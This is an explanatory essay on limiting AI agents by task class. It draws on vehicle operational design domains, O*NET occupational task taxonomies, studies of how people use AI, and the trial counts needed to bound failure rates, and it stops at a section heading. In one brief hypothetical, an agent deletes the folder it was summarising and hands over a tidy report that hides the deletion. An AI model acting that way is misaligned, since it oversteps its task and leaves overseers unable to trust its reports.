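# Using task categories to limit what AI agents are deployed to do

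## Road type in vehicle safety, and what a task class would have to do

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, browsing the web, editing files or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only returns text. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as taking instructions from a person, reasoning and planning over several steps, and invoking tools whose effects shape what it observes next. A tool call is one use of one tool, such as a single file edit or web request. A session is everything the agent does from receiving a request until it stops, which may include one tool call or several hundred.

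Organisations usually want an agent for a particular kind of work, such as coding, web browsing, customer service or data analysis. A category of this sort is a task class, and a statement that an agent may do work only in certain classes is a task bound. "We use this agent for customer service only" is a loose task bound. Makers of automated vehicles similarly state the kinds of road on which a vehicle may drive itself. Whether this similarity helps someone writing a task bound depends on what the limit on roads accomplishes.

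### The operational design domain

In vehicle engineering, an operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which an automated system should work safely. The usual definition comes from J3016, a document published by the engineering standards body SAE International. As quoted in Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, it includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or roadway features. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on well-maintained, fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a vehicle that stays within a defined area and drives only in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

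Road type is one of many attributes in an operational design domain (ODD). The International Organization for Standardization's standard 34503 (ISO, 2023) arranges these attributes in a hierarchy, with scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (such as other traffic) at the top and the type of "drivable area" under scenery. ISO also distinguishes three easily confused concepts. The ODD is a specification of the system, the target operational domain is the set of real conditions in which the system will have to operate, and the current operational domain is whatever surrounds the vehicle at a given moment. ISO warns that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

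The same three-way split applies to agents. The task bound is the specification, the requests customers will actually send are the target domain, and the work the agent is doing at a given tool call is the current domain. A company that writes a task bound controls only the specification, which its customers have not read.

### Road type in one rule: UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed within a lane for extended periods. A driver can switch such a system on only when seven conditions hold. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and must be available to take back control. No failure may affect the system's safe operation, its data recorder must work, and it must pass a self-check. The environment and infrastructure must allow the operation. The vehicle must also be on a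 road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and that has, by design, a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. If any condition stops being met, the system must generally prompt the driver to take over immediately.

The road condition describes the road by two properties and does not use the word "motorway". Each property removes one kind of hazard. The ban keeps pedestrians and cyclists off the carriageway, and the barrier keeps oncoming traffic on its own side. Someone copying this method for agents would describe a task class by what it excludes, such as payments or messages to outsiders, and would worry less about its name.

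The road condition has also stayed the same while the speed limit has more than doubled. The original text of UN R157 came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, provided that any system that drives faster than 60 km/h can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. Both versions describe the permitted roads in the same words.

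### Six requirements

Road type works well in a rule like this because it does six things. A task class would have to do the same six, or the person drafting the bound would have to make up for the missing ones in some other way.

1. Advance statement: a manufacturer can name the road type before the trip.
2. Observability: the vehicle can recognise the road type during the trip.
3. Visible boundaries: the road type changes only at places that anyone can see.
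4. Hazard information: anyone who knows the road type knows a good deal about the hazards present.
5. Transfer of evidence: test results from one road hold for other roads of the same type.
6. Coverage: the types together take in the whole road network, with little overlap.

Road type is usable in a rule because it can be known in advance, so the manufacturer, the regulator and the driver can all agree on the limit before a trip starts. A driver can check on a map that a route is motorway all the way, but can't be sure what the weather will be. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator, makes the same distinction, giving roadway type as an example of an attribute that people can determine in advance and traffic as an example of one that changes with time. A limit based on road type still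 has gaps. UN Regulation 157 lists road construction and missing lane markings among its unplanned events, and a map still shows a road as motorway after its markings have been removed.

Observability matters because nobody can enforce a limit that can't be checked during the trip. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification that the British standards body BSI withdrew in March 2025, requires the driving system to monitor its ODD attributes as it drives. Thorn and colleagues likewise want a feature to recognise whether it is inside its ODD, and specifically mention transitions between roadway types. Road type is fairly easy to recognise because map position, signs, barriers and lane markings are separate clues that normally agree. Rain is harder because it varies continuously, and somebody has to decide how much of it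 counts as heavy.

Vehicles join and leave a motorway by slip roads, so a sign, a painted line and a curve in the road mark where the road type changes. UN Regulation 157 treats a motorway exit as a planned event, known when the driver switches the system on. The system must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver didn't respond. This arrangement depends on visible boundaries, but these boundaries are imperfect. Thorn and colleagues report a complaint from the National Society of Professional Engineers that SAE's domains are too broad, because a vehicle may enter and leave many smaller domains, such as toll roads, on a single route.

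Road type is limited because it affects which hazards a vehicle meets. Thorn and colleagues observe that a pedestrian may be expected at an intersection but rarely on a freeway, and that crash rates also differ between road types. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, whose urban routes include pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system for a four-lane divided road in dry weather. The two will meet different situations, many of which a safety assessor can list from the ODD alone. UN Regulation 157 applies to roads where pedestrians are banned, but it still requires the system, at up to 60 km/h, to avoid hitting a person who walks across in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. The system must also have some strategy for a vehicle coming the wrong way in its own lane. Limiting the road type can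 therefore make a hazard rare, but engineers still have to plan for it.

The regulation assumes that evidence from some roads applies to others. The manufacturer submits one vehicle that represents the type, a technical service tests it on a track and on public roads, and the resulting approval holds for all roads that meet the description, including those where nobody ran a test. Countries that apply the regulation also recognise one another's approvals, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. This makes sense only if one motorway is a good guide to the next. A broad category is more demanding, though. Under Khastgir's specification, anyone who defines an ODD at a high level must comply with everything beneath it, so a claim about "motorways" covers those with active traffic management as well as those without. Traffic rules also differ between countries, and the system must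 obey those of whichever country it is in.

Khastgir says there are five main types of drivable area but lists seven: motorways, radial roads (the British A-roads), distributor roads (B-roads), minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. Most stretches of road clearly belong to one type. The categories in Thorn and colleagues overlap more, since one city street can be "urban", "one-way" and "multi-lane". Clear categories are not enough, though. Thorn and colleagues describe a California research programme that began with three areas of operation, Rural, Urban and Freeway/Highway. These cover nearly everything, but the researchers dropped them as too coarse.

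### The road as people see it and as the machine sees it

All six requirements describe the road as a person would. Ryan and McDermid, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, argue that this is the approach's weak point. When engineers build a physical component for a temperature range, a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range, and the operator understands the range much as the designer did. Neither is true of machine learning. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions under which it works well may not match any category that people would think to write down.

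Their light-hearted example is a piece of street art on a building that an image-recognition network labelled as a bus. Their serious one is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The automated vehicle failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle. It kept changing its classification, lost the trajectory each time, and never warned the distracted safety driver. They think that tightening the written ODD or adding more test cases would close a few more gaps at best, and might leave engineers overconfident. They would rather examine the trained network to find out where it actually works, and then build monitors for that domain, which they note may change with each round of retraining.

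This short position paper reports no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid admit that they do not know how feasible their proposal is. But the objection seems right, and it is most serious for transferring evidence between roads, since two roads that look alike to an engineer may not look alike to a network. It should worry people who write task bounds even more, because people invented categories such as "customer service" and "data analysis" to organise offices and payrolls, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model's competence to divide along the same lines.

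### Khlaaf's proposal to extend the ODD to AI

The fullest attempt to apply the ODD beyond vehicles is Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a report for the security company Trail of Bits. She objects that most audits of AI systems examine general properties of a model without considering where people will use it. She thinks this has made risk evaluation intractable for general-purpose models, because each application has its own risks and there are too many applications to assess.

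Her ODD has five categories. The first, "Application/Domain", has 17 example areas, including human health, law, finance and economics, journalism and media, and security and defence. The others are the people involved ("Users/Agents"), the part of the system through which harm arises ("Vector"), protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. If a model will work in several areas, she asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use because, she argues, the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different areas.

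The assessor first fixes the application area and decides which level of the system to examine, such as its design or its implementation. The assessor then works through every category and subcategory, including those that do not look risky, and records each hazard that arises from their combination. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Its risk combines the severity of the harm, on a four-step scale, with its probability, on a five-step scale. In one of her entries, the system is a skin-cancer classifier, the area is human health, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the data under-represent some groups, so the classifier misses cancers on darker skin. Her template lists this risk as critical and probable. The assessor then adds mitigations and rates the risk again, repeating the cycle until no undesirable risk remains.

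Khlaaf justifies evaluating AI models one use at a time by analogy with aircraft certification. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements. They have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for all domains, and nobody considers this a defect of aviation safety. She concludes that it would be just as unproductive to suppose that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model for all conceivable tasks, when an assessor can start by evaluating it properly for one use.

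This is persuasive as advice to assessors, but it only partly supports task bounds, because the comparison overlooks that a certified aircraft has a fixed shape, which determines most of what it can do. A general model that has passed an assessment for customer service can still write malware, or try to, as well as it could the day before. The assessment covers one use, and something else has to restrict the model to that use.

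Khlaaf's application areas also raise smaller difficulties. She leaves the estimation of likelihoods outside her scope, so the areas help an assessor find hazards but don't supply their probabilities, which a risk estimate also needs. The areas are also mostly sectors of society rather than classes of task. Customer-service agents in a hospital and a shoe shop belong to the same task class but different areas, and a coding agent could be used in all 17. The areas also overlap much more than British road types do. A maker of insulin pumps, for example, could fall under human health, manufacturing, and safety-critical infrastructure. Khlaaf offers the list as an illustration and expects users to adapt it, so these difficulties hardly refute her approach, but a usable vocabulary still has to be developed.

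### General-purpose agents and agents with fixed tools

How hard that work is depends on the agent. A domain-specific agent has a short, fixed set of tools for one line of work. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might be able to look up an order, issue a refund below a set limit and send a reply to the customer, and do nothing else. An assessor can identify most of its hazards from that list: a mistaken refund, a leaked address, a misleading reply. The agent is easy to monitor, since every tool call is one of three. It cannot deploy software, because it has no tool for doing so. Here the tool list does what the barrier does on a motorway, and the name "customer service" is little more than a convenient label for that list.

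Even this agent runs on a general model. A customer can ask it for legal advice or a school essay, and it can write either in a reply without misusing any tool. Fixed tools limit an agent's effects on databases and bank accounts much better than they limit what it writes.

A general-purpose agent with a command line and a web browser can write software, analyse a spreadsheet, book a flight or move money. Running a script may be part of coding, data analysis or server administration, so it is often impossible to tell from a single tool call which class of work the agent is doing. Nothing like a motorway slip road marks the move from one class to another, and the agent may change class halfway through a request because that is the sensible way to finish it. Khlaaf's point about intractability applies in full, since nobody can list the uses in advance. An operator can still declare that the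 agent is for coding only, but the agent keeps all its tools.

One response is to leave task classes aside and limit something easier to check. Bensalem and colleagues define an ODD for agents by physical surroundings, what the agent can perceive, context such as time and occupancy, rules of authorisation, and social norms such as privacy, but not by task class. Within that domain they set an "autonomy envelope", which limits the agent's level of autonomy, its actions and tools, and how long it can run before a checkpoint. Types of task enter earlier, as exclusions that a separate layer derives from users' roles and ethical rules. In their running example, a caregiver sends a service robot to check on people in three rooms, and the system blocks part of the plan because one room is closed for a clinical procedure. Limits on physical surroundings make good sense for a robot in a corridor but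 very little for an agent that answers e-mail, though limits on tools and authorisation apply to both.

Restricting tools alone, however, barely limits a general-purpose agent, because the command line it needs for coding is also what it would need for nearly everything else. A task bound for such an agent therefore has to distinguish between tasks that use the same tools, and whether it can do so depends on which of the six requirements the task class meets.

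## Choosing a vocabulary: occupational classifications of tasks

A task bound needs names for tasks, which its drafter can invent or borrow. A company can invent names that suit it, but every customer, auditor and insurer then has to learn what that company means by "operations support". Researchers who study how people use AI at work have mostly borrowed names, usually from O*NET, a free database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET is best known for helping people find suitable jobs, so it probably doesn't suit AI permissions perfectly.

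### How O*NET divides work

O*NET is organized by occupation, and most occupations have a list of task statements, each a short sentence about something workers in that occupation do. For example, one statement from genetics laboratory work is "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs." Because every statement belongs to an occupation, similar work in two jobs appears as two statements. O*NET's analysts therefore link the statements to work activities, which aren't specific to any occupation and have three levels of breadth.

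| Level | Entries | What one entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1,016 | A job title with a definition |
| Task statement | 18,796 | Something that workers in one occupation do |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | An activity that similar statements have in common |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | A group of related detailed activities |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | A very broad kind of activity, such as "Working with Computers" |

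The first four counts come from version 30.3, released in May 2026. The last comes from *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026), which uses O*NET to study what people ask AI models to do.

Finding the broader activities for a task statement takes two look-ups. One file links each statement to its detailed activities, and another lists the intermediate and generalized activity above each detailed one. O*NET has 23,850 links between its 18,796 statements and their detailed activities, so some statements have more than one. Each detailed activity has about eleven links on average.

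Similar classifications exist outside the United States. The International Labour Organization publishes the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which groups jobs by their tasks and the skill they need, and many national statistics offices base their own classifications on it. The European Commission's ESCO divides the ISCO groups into more specific occupations and lists the skills for each. A European company might prefer either, but its categories would not match those in the studies of AI use discussed below, which all use O*NET.

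### One statement, followed upwards

The chromosome statement shows what happens to a task as its description gets broader. The task is to choose a method for staining chromosomes so that each pair shows a recognisable pattern of bands. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) places this statement in a hierarchy built by taking O*NET apart and reorganising it. The nearest entry is "Select method". Above it, in order, are "Select", "Decide", "Create information", "Act on information" (nicknamed "Think") and "Act", the root of the hierarchy.

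Each higher level of the classification covers more kinds of work and indicates less about what could go wrong. "Select method" at least suggests a choice that somebody will act on, whereas "Create information" covers both writing a limerick and forging an invoice.

Cai and colleagues built their hierarchy, which they call an ontology, because a single O*NET statement often joins several actions, making it hard to tell which one matters in a given case. They split the statements into "atomic activities", each with one verb and one object, and grouped these under broader "generic activities". The current version has 39,603 entries, including 15,989 atomic activities, 1,113 generic ones and the original O*NET statements, with a median depth of nine levels. Splitting the statements helps anyone writing a task bound, because permission for a compound statement covers every action in it, including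 a risky one that may appear only in a subordinate clause.

The ontology also has an inheritance rule, under which whatever is true of a parent activity is presumed true of its descendants unless someone records an exception. If AI can be useful for "Write", it can probably be useful for "Write report" and "Write email", though Cai and colleagues make an exception for deeply personal love letters. A task bound has to work in much the same way, by permitting a broad activity and listing the exclusions.

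Cai and colleagues expect usefulness to pass down the hierarchy, but safety is much less likely to do so. An email to one colleague and an email to ten thousand customers both fall under "Write email", but only the second could start a panic.

Some activities also belong to two parent categories. "Transfer information" falls under both "Think" and "Interact", because it involves both handling information and dealing with somebody. If a company permitted "Think" and forbade "Interact", its rules would not settle whether an agent may transfer information. This gap is large. Cai and colleagues classified 13,275 AI applications from a website that lists such products, and 22% fell under this one activity. They found none under "Authorize", "Assign" or "Order" (in the sense of giving orders). Those categories could be useful in a list of exclusions, since they cover acts of authority over other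 people. However, the figures count products on offer, and the study labeled each product only by its primary activity, which a general-purpose agent does not have in any useful sense.

### How researchers match real use to the list

A vocabulary is more useful to a drafter if somebody has measured how often each term comes up. The AI company Anthropic has published most of these measurements. In the first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa and colleagues (2025) matched more than four million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, to O*NET tasks. Software development and writing together made up nearly half of the use.

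Language models have difficulty choosing well among nearly 19,000 task statements at once. According to Somerstep and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers first clustered the tasks into a hierarchy of their own, and a language model then searched down through it. The model chooses a broad group that fits the conversation, then a narrower group inside it, until it reaches a task. This makes the problem manageable, but a wrong choice early on rules out the right task unless the search keeps several branches open.

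The clustering depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Somerstep and colleagues tested several embedding models by comparing the distance between the embeddings of pairs of O*NET entries with the number of steps separating those entries in O*NET's own hierarchy. The correlation was 0.2 for the model that Anthropic used, 0.25 for the one they chose and 0.31 for a larger version of it. They consider these results good, and their model does beat Anthropic's, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak by most standards. It suggests that tasks that sound alike are often not close together in O*NET's hierarchy.

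This check also covers only one stage of the process. A language model makes the final choice in both studies, and it may well be more accurate than the embeddings. Agreement between two sets of distances is not direct evidence that any particular label is right. The most useful evidence for a drafter would be a comparison with the labels that people familiar with the job would give the same conversations.

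According to Somerstep and colleagues, teams at Microsoft (Tomlinson et al.) and OpenAI (Chatterji et al.) assigned conversations only to the 332 intermediate activities, two levels above the task statements, which loses the detail of individual tasks. This may be a sensible trade for measuring demand, because there are about 57 task statements for every intermediate activity, so a model choosing among the activities has far fewer near-duplicates to confuse.

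The loss is more serious for a task bound, because the occupation disappears along with the detail. A nurse's task and a shop assistant's can fall under the same activity, which removes whatever the job title implied about the setting. OpenAI's most common activities at the broadest level include "Thinking Creatively", "Working with Computers" and "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". Almost any request to an agent could be described as making decisions and solving problems.

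### When a chat matches three tasks

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all used private conversations, so outsiders can't check their labels. Somerstep and colleagues therefore used WildChat, a public collection of conversations gathered by offering people free access to ChatGPT. After removing duplicates and non-English chats, they had 1,674,316 chats. They then used a language model to select the work-related ones, which left 789,768, or 47%.

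They then matched the work-related chats to O*NET in three steps. A model summarised what the user wanted in a single request. An embedding search found the three O*NET statements closest to that summary. Finally, another model, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to keep any of the three where "the core skill or activity overlaps".

Of the 668,380 chats that matched at least one task, 416,611 kept all three, 169,835 kept two, and only 81,934 (about 12%) kept one. The lenient instruction probably explains much of this, since almost any two pieces of office writing share a core skill. O*NET's structure must also contribute, because the same activity appears under many occupations in slightly different words. The search supplied at most three statements per chat, so nobody knows how many would have passed if it had supplied ten.

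Matching one request to several tasks does little harm to an index of use. Somerstep and colleagues weight each occupation by its share of a chat's tasks, and over hundreds of thousands of chats many of the mistakes should cancel out. Enforcing a task bound is different because a person or program has to decide on each request separately. Suppose a request matches three tasks and the bound permits only one of them. If one match is enough, users can get almost anything approved by finding a permitted task that overlaps with what they want. If all three must be permitted, the agent will turn down ordinary work because the search happened to return a neighbouring job's version of the same task.

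The labels can also be surprising. Somerstep and colleagues found more use in protective services, the group of occupations that includes policing, than Anthropic did. They attribute this to translation, which they say belongs to that group. A company that excluded protective services to keep its agent away from police work might therefore also ban translation. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reports that the share of Claude.ai conversations with tasks from management occupations rose from 3% to 5%, partly because people used Claude to respond to customer questions. Managers do answer customers, so the label is accurate, but it would confuse a shop that limits its agent to customer service.

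The two indexes also differ on how many occupations use AI heavily and which ones they are. Anthropic's first study estimated that about 4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, while the open index puts this at 0.4%. Computing ranks first among the occupations that use AI heavily in Anthropic's data, and the arts rank first in the open index. The labelling method can't explain all of these differences, because the users, dates and models also differ, and Somerstep and colleagues adjusted their threshold for a smaller dataset. A drafter who wants to know how common a task is should still expect the answer to depend on which index they use.

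### The latest figures, and what long sessions did to them

*Learning curves* covers a sample of one million conversations from one week in February 2026, taken from Claude.ai and the API that developers use to build Claude into their products. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. The ten most common O*NET tasks accounted for 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% in November 2025. The top ten on the API accounted for 33%. Personal use had risen to 42% of Claude.ai conversations and coursework had fallen to 12%, leaving a little under half for work.

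Agents already caused a problem for these figures because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, breaks a piece of work into many smaller calls to the model, and Anthropic labelled each call as a separate task.

By June, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using Claude. A year earlier most use had been conversation, but much of it now consisted of long sessions in Claude Code and in Cowork, another product in which Claude carries out extended work. Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and began to publish separate figures for the developer interface and for chat and Cowork together. It also introduced a classifier that labels each conversation by its main output, or "artifact", with more than 30 categories such as explanations, documents, apps and recipes.

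In the June 2026 edition, computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of American jobs. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of jobs. Personal conversations made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. The classifier found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%).

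A list of outputs could serve as the vocabulary for a task bound instead of a list of occupational tasks. It is short, ordinary people understand it, and it has room for recipes. But it doesn't separate the purposes a company would care about, since 42% of translations were for work and 44% were personal. A larger problem is that an output exists only when the work is finished. If an agent deleted the folder it was summarising and then produced a tidy report, the label would record only the report.

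The most useful finding for a drafter is that the same task can get different amounts of supervision in different products. Anthropic's classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Claude Code got a higher average rating than chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 outputs compared, and the average gap across all conversations was 0.37 points. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

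Two uses with the same task label, such as "writing blog posts", can differ greatly in how many chances a person has to notice a mistake. A limit that permits the task permits both uses. Anthropic expects labelling to get harder, partly because AI systems may increasingly interact with one another in ways that simple classifiers can't capture.

It also matters who does the rating. Anthropic (2026) measured things like task complexity, autonomy and success for *Economic primitives*, a January 2026 report, by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts. This is a reasonable way to handle a million conversations, but it means that the success rates in these reports are Claude's judgements of work done by a model from the same family.

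### Writing a bound in O*NET's terms

O*NET has clear advantages for a drafter. Anyone may copy or adapt it under a Creative Commons licence, so the company, its customers and its auditor can all read the same definitions. It covers paid work across the US economy, and anyone can check whether a given occupation is on the list. It is available in machine-readable formats, and every entry has a permanent web identifier. It easily meets the requirement of advance statement, one of the six that road type meets, because a company can name the permitted tasks before the agent starts.

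The permanent identifiers always lead to the latest version of an entry, and the entries change. O*NET's *What's New?* page lists version 31.0, released in August 2026, which revised 218 occupations, changed the detailed activities of 205 and updated the emerging tasks of 49. A bound that only links to an O*NET entry could change in meaning without anyone at the company editing it, so it should name the version and include a copy of the wording.

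O*NET covers job tasks well but covers little else that people ask of an AI model. In the WildChat data, 53% of the chats had nothing to do with work, and about 15% of the work-related ones matched no O*NET task even under the lenient rule, so only about 40% of all the chats received a label. This somewhat understates coverage for business use, since people who accept free access to a chatbot are not typical of business customers, and an agent inside an accounting firm would get far fewer personal requests. But an agent that serves the public will be asked to plan holidays and settle arguments, so the drafter needs at least one additional class for personal requests.

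O*NET also omits work that only agents do, such as handing part of a job to another agent, writing notes for their own later use, or checking another model's output. Its statements describe what people in an occupation do, so an activity that no person performs doesn't fit under any occupation. This limits what O*NET can cover even as it grows. Version 30.3 listed 328 new or revised statements that its staff had proposed for future data collection.

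Tools and access are the most important gap. O*NET does record software, with 31,821 entries in version 30.3, but it lists them by occupation rather than by task, and they describe what human workers use. It also rates the conditions in which people work, and a report of September 2026 recommends expanding those ratings from 57 elements to 81, with new ones for remote work and electronic performance monitoring. None of this specifies which accounts a worker can open, how much money they can spend, or whether a particular action can be undone. Job descriptions for people can leave these things out because employers control them separately, through passwords, spending limits and supervision. A company that uses a task statement as an agent's permission has to add such controls itself, because the statement doesn't include them.

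Suppose two agents in the same laboratory are each permitted to "select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs". One reads a technologist's description of a specimen, recommends a method and gives its reasons, and the technologist decides. The other has access to the laboratory's scheduling system and staining machine. It selects a method, books the machine and starts the run on a patient's slides. If the specimen was small, there may be no cells left for another attempt.

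Both agents do what the statement describes. A classifier reading their sessions should give them the same O*NET label, the same detailed activity and the same place in the ontology of Cai and colleagues. Yet a sensible laboratory would let the first agent work with almost no restrictions and would want the second to stop for a person's approval before each run. The agents differ only in what they can affect and whether anyone can undo the effects. A more precise task statement would not separate them, because this one is already as precise as a laboratory manager could want.

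## Choosing how finely to divide tasks

The drafter of a list of task classes has to decide its granularity, meaning how finely it divides work, even though more precise wording could not have separated the laboratory's two agents. For example, a shop that uses an agent to handle refund requests could describe the permitted work at any of four levels.

| Description | Permits | Forbids | Leaves unclear |
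|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Almost anything people do at a desk, including payroll and contracts | Physical work | Whether the agent may spend money at all |
| Customer service | Answering questions, dealing with complaints, changing accounts, paying refunds | Payroll, programming, dealing with suppliers | Whether the agent may offer vouchers or reply to a legal threat |
| Handling refunds | Deciding on and paying refunds of any size | Questions about delivery, other complaints | Whether the agent may make exceptions to the shop's policy |
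| Refunding orders under 50 dollars within 30 days | Paying back small, recent orders | Larger or older orders, and everything else | Whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery |

The first two rows leave open what sort of work the shop meant, so two managers could disagree about it. The last row leaves open only what a definition can settle. Software can also enforce that row's limits, because a payment system can compare an amount and a date with fixed values and refuse to pay, whatever the language model writes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether the evidence about an AI system justifies using it, gives a similar check on refunds as an example of a claim that an assessor can test. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method empirically. The narrow description is less convenient for customers, because someone who wants a refund often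 also wants to know when the replacement will arrive, and this agent could not answer.

Broad classes combine work that needs very different amounts of care. *AgentHabit* (2026), which compares how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts 1,058 categories of requests to Claude into 86 subdomains and 17 domains. One domain, "Technical Systems Security", includes technical documentation, cyber threat analysis, and game interaction. A company that permitted this domain so that an agent could write manuals would also permit the agent to analyze cyber threats.

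Some engineers recommend the other extreme. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks* advises giving each agent one function, with its own prompt and tools, and rejecting out-of-scope requests before they reach the model. The argument is that a narrow agent is easier to test and its failures are easier to contain. This is sensible, although AWS has a commercial interest in the advice because it sells the service on which it suggests running these agents. The guidance recommends testing each agent on representative inputs but doesn't specify how many, which matters a great deal when there are many classes.

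### How many trials each class needs

Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent mishandles fewer than 1% of refund requests, and it tests the agent on n requests without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of exactly 1% and 100 requests, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so 100 clean results are weak evidence. The chance first falls below 5% at 299 requests. After 299 clean results, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, meaning that a rate of 1% or more would produce that many clean results less than 5% of the time.

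The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials. At 95% confidence the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. According to Srivastava, bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1% require 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the calculation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to Quality Digest, manufacturers commonly use an equivalent formula to decide how many samples to inspect.

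If each class needs its own evidence, the total grows in proportion to the number of classes. For O*NET's levels, the minimum totals are:

| O*NET level | Classes | Clean trials to show failure below 1% | Clean trials to show failure below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized activities | 41 | 12,300 | 123,000 |
| Intermediate activities | 332 | 99,300 | 994,000 |
| Detailed activities | 2,087 | 624,000 | 6.3 million |
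| Task statements | 18,796 | 5.6 million | 56 million |

A team that can run 3,000 trials can therefore test ten classes to the 1% limit, or one class to 0.1%. Testing seven road types to the 1% limit would take about 2,100 trials. If vehicle engineers also distinguish three kinds of weather, and day from night, they have 42 combinations and need about 12,600 trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can list every driving situation and requires the test cases to cover all the essential ones.

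These totals are minimums because they assume no failures. If the shop sees one failure, it needs 473 trials rather than 299. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. The 95% confidence level also applies to each class separately. If an agent failed exactly 1% of the time in each of the 332 intermediate activities, about 16 of them would pass by luck. A team that wanted 95% confidence in all 332 together would need about 876 trials without a failure in each, or 291,000 altogether.

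The team also has to choose the acceptable failure rate before it starts testing. Otherwise it could run 50 clean trials and then set the limit at 6% to fit the result. In Srivastava's scheme, a claim stays "Unresolved" if the upper bound on the failure rate is above the limit chosen in advance, and unresolved claims do not count as safe.

### Independent and representative trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the requests the agent will get in use. Running the same test many times breaks the first assumption. Suppose an agent always fails on the 5% of refund requests that involve two currencies and never on any others. A team that picks 20 requests at random and runs each one 15 times has 300 results. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 involves two currencies, in which case all 300 results are clean and the team reports a failure rate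 below 1%. If the team had picked 300 different requests at random, it would almost certainly have found the problem.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), Milletarì and Kundu measured a similar effect in a simulation of 20 tasks, each attempted 20 times. The correct standard error of the average success rate (roughly, how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth) was 0.073. When they wrongly treated the 400 attempts as 400 different tasks, it was 0.025. More attempts at the same tasks reduce the noise in each task's score, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the possible tasks.

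Published results often count attempts in ways that do not fit the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted challenges and gave each one 30 attempts. It adds that a reported failure rate of 0% means little unless the developer gives the number of trials.

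Trials are representative if their inputs match the system's operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs it will receive in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea from software engineering to language models. Testers tend to write tidy refund requests with an order number, whereas customers forget the number or complain about two orders at once. The shop would do better to sample from its past correspondence, but a company with a new product may have nothing to sample from. Running more trials from the same unrepresentative set will not help.

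### Sharing evidence between similar classes

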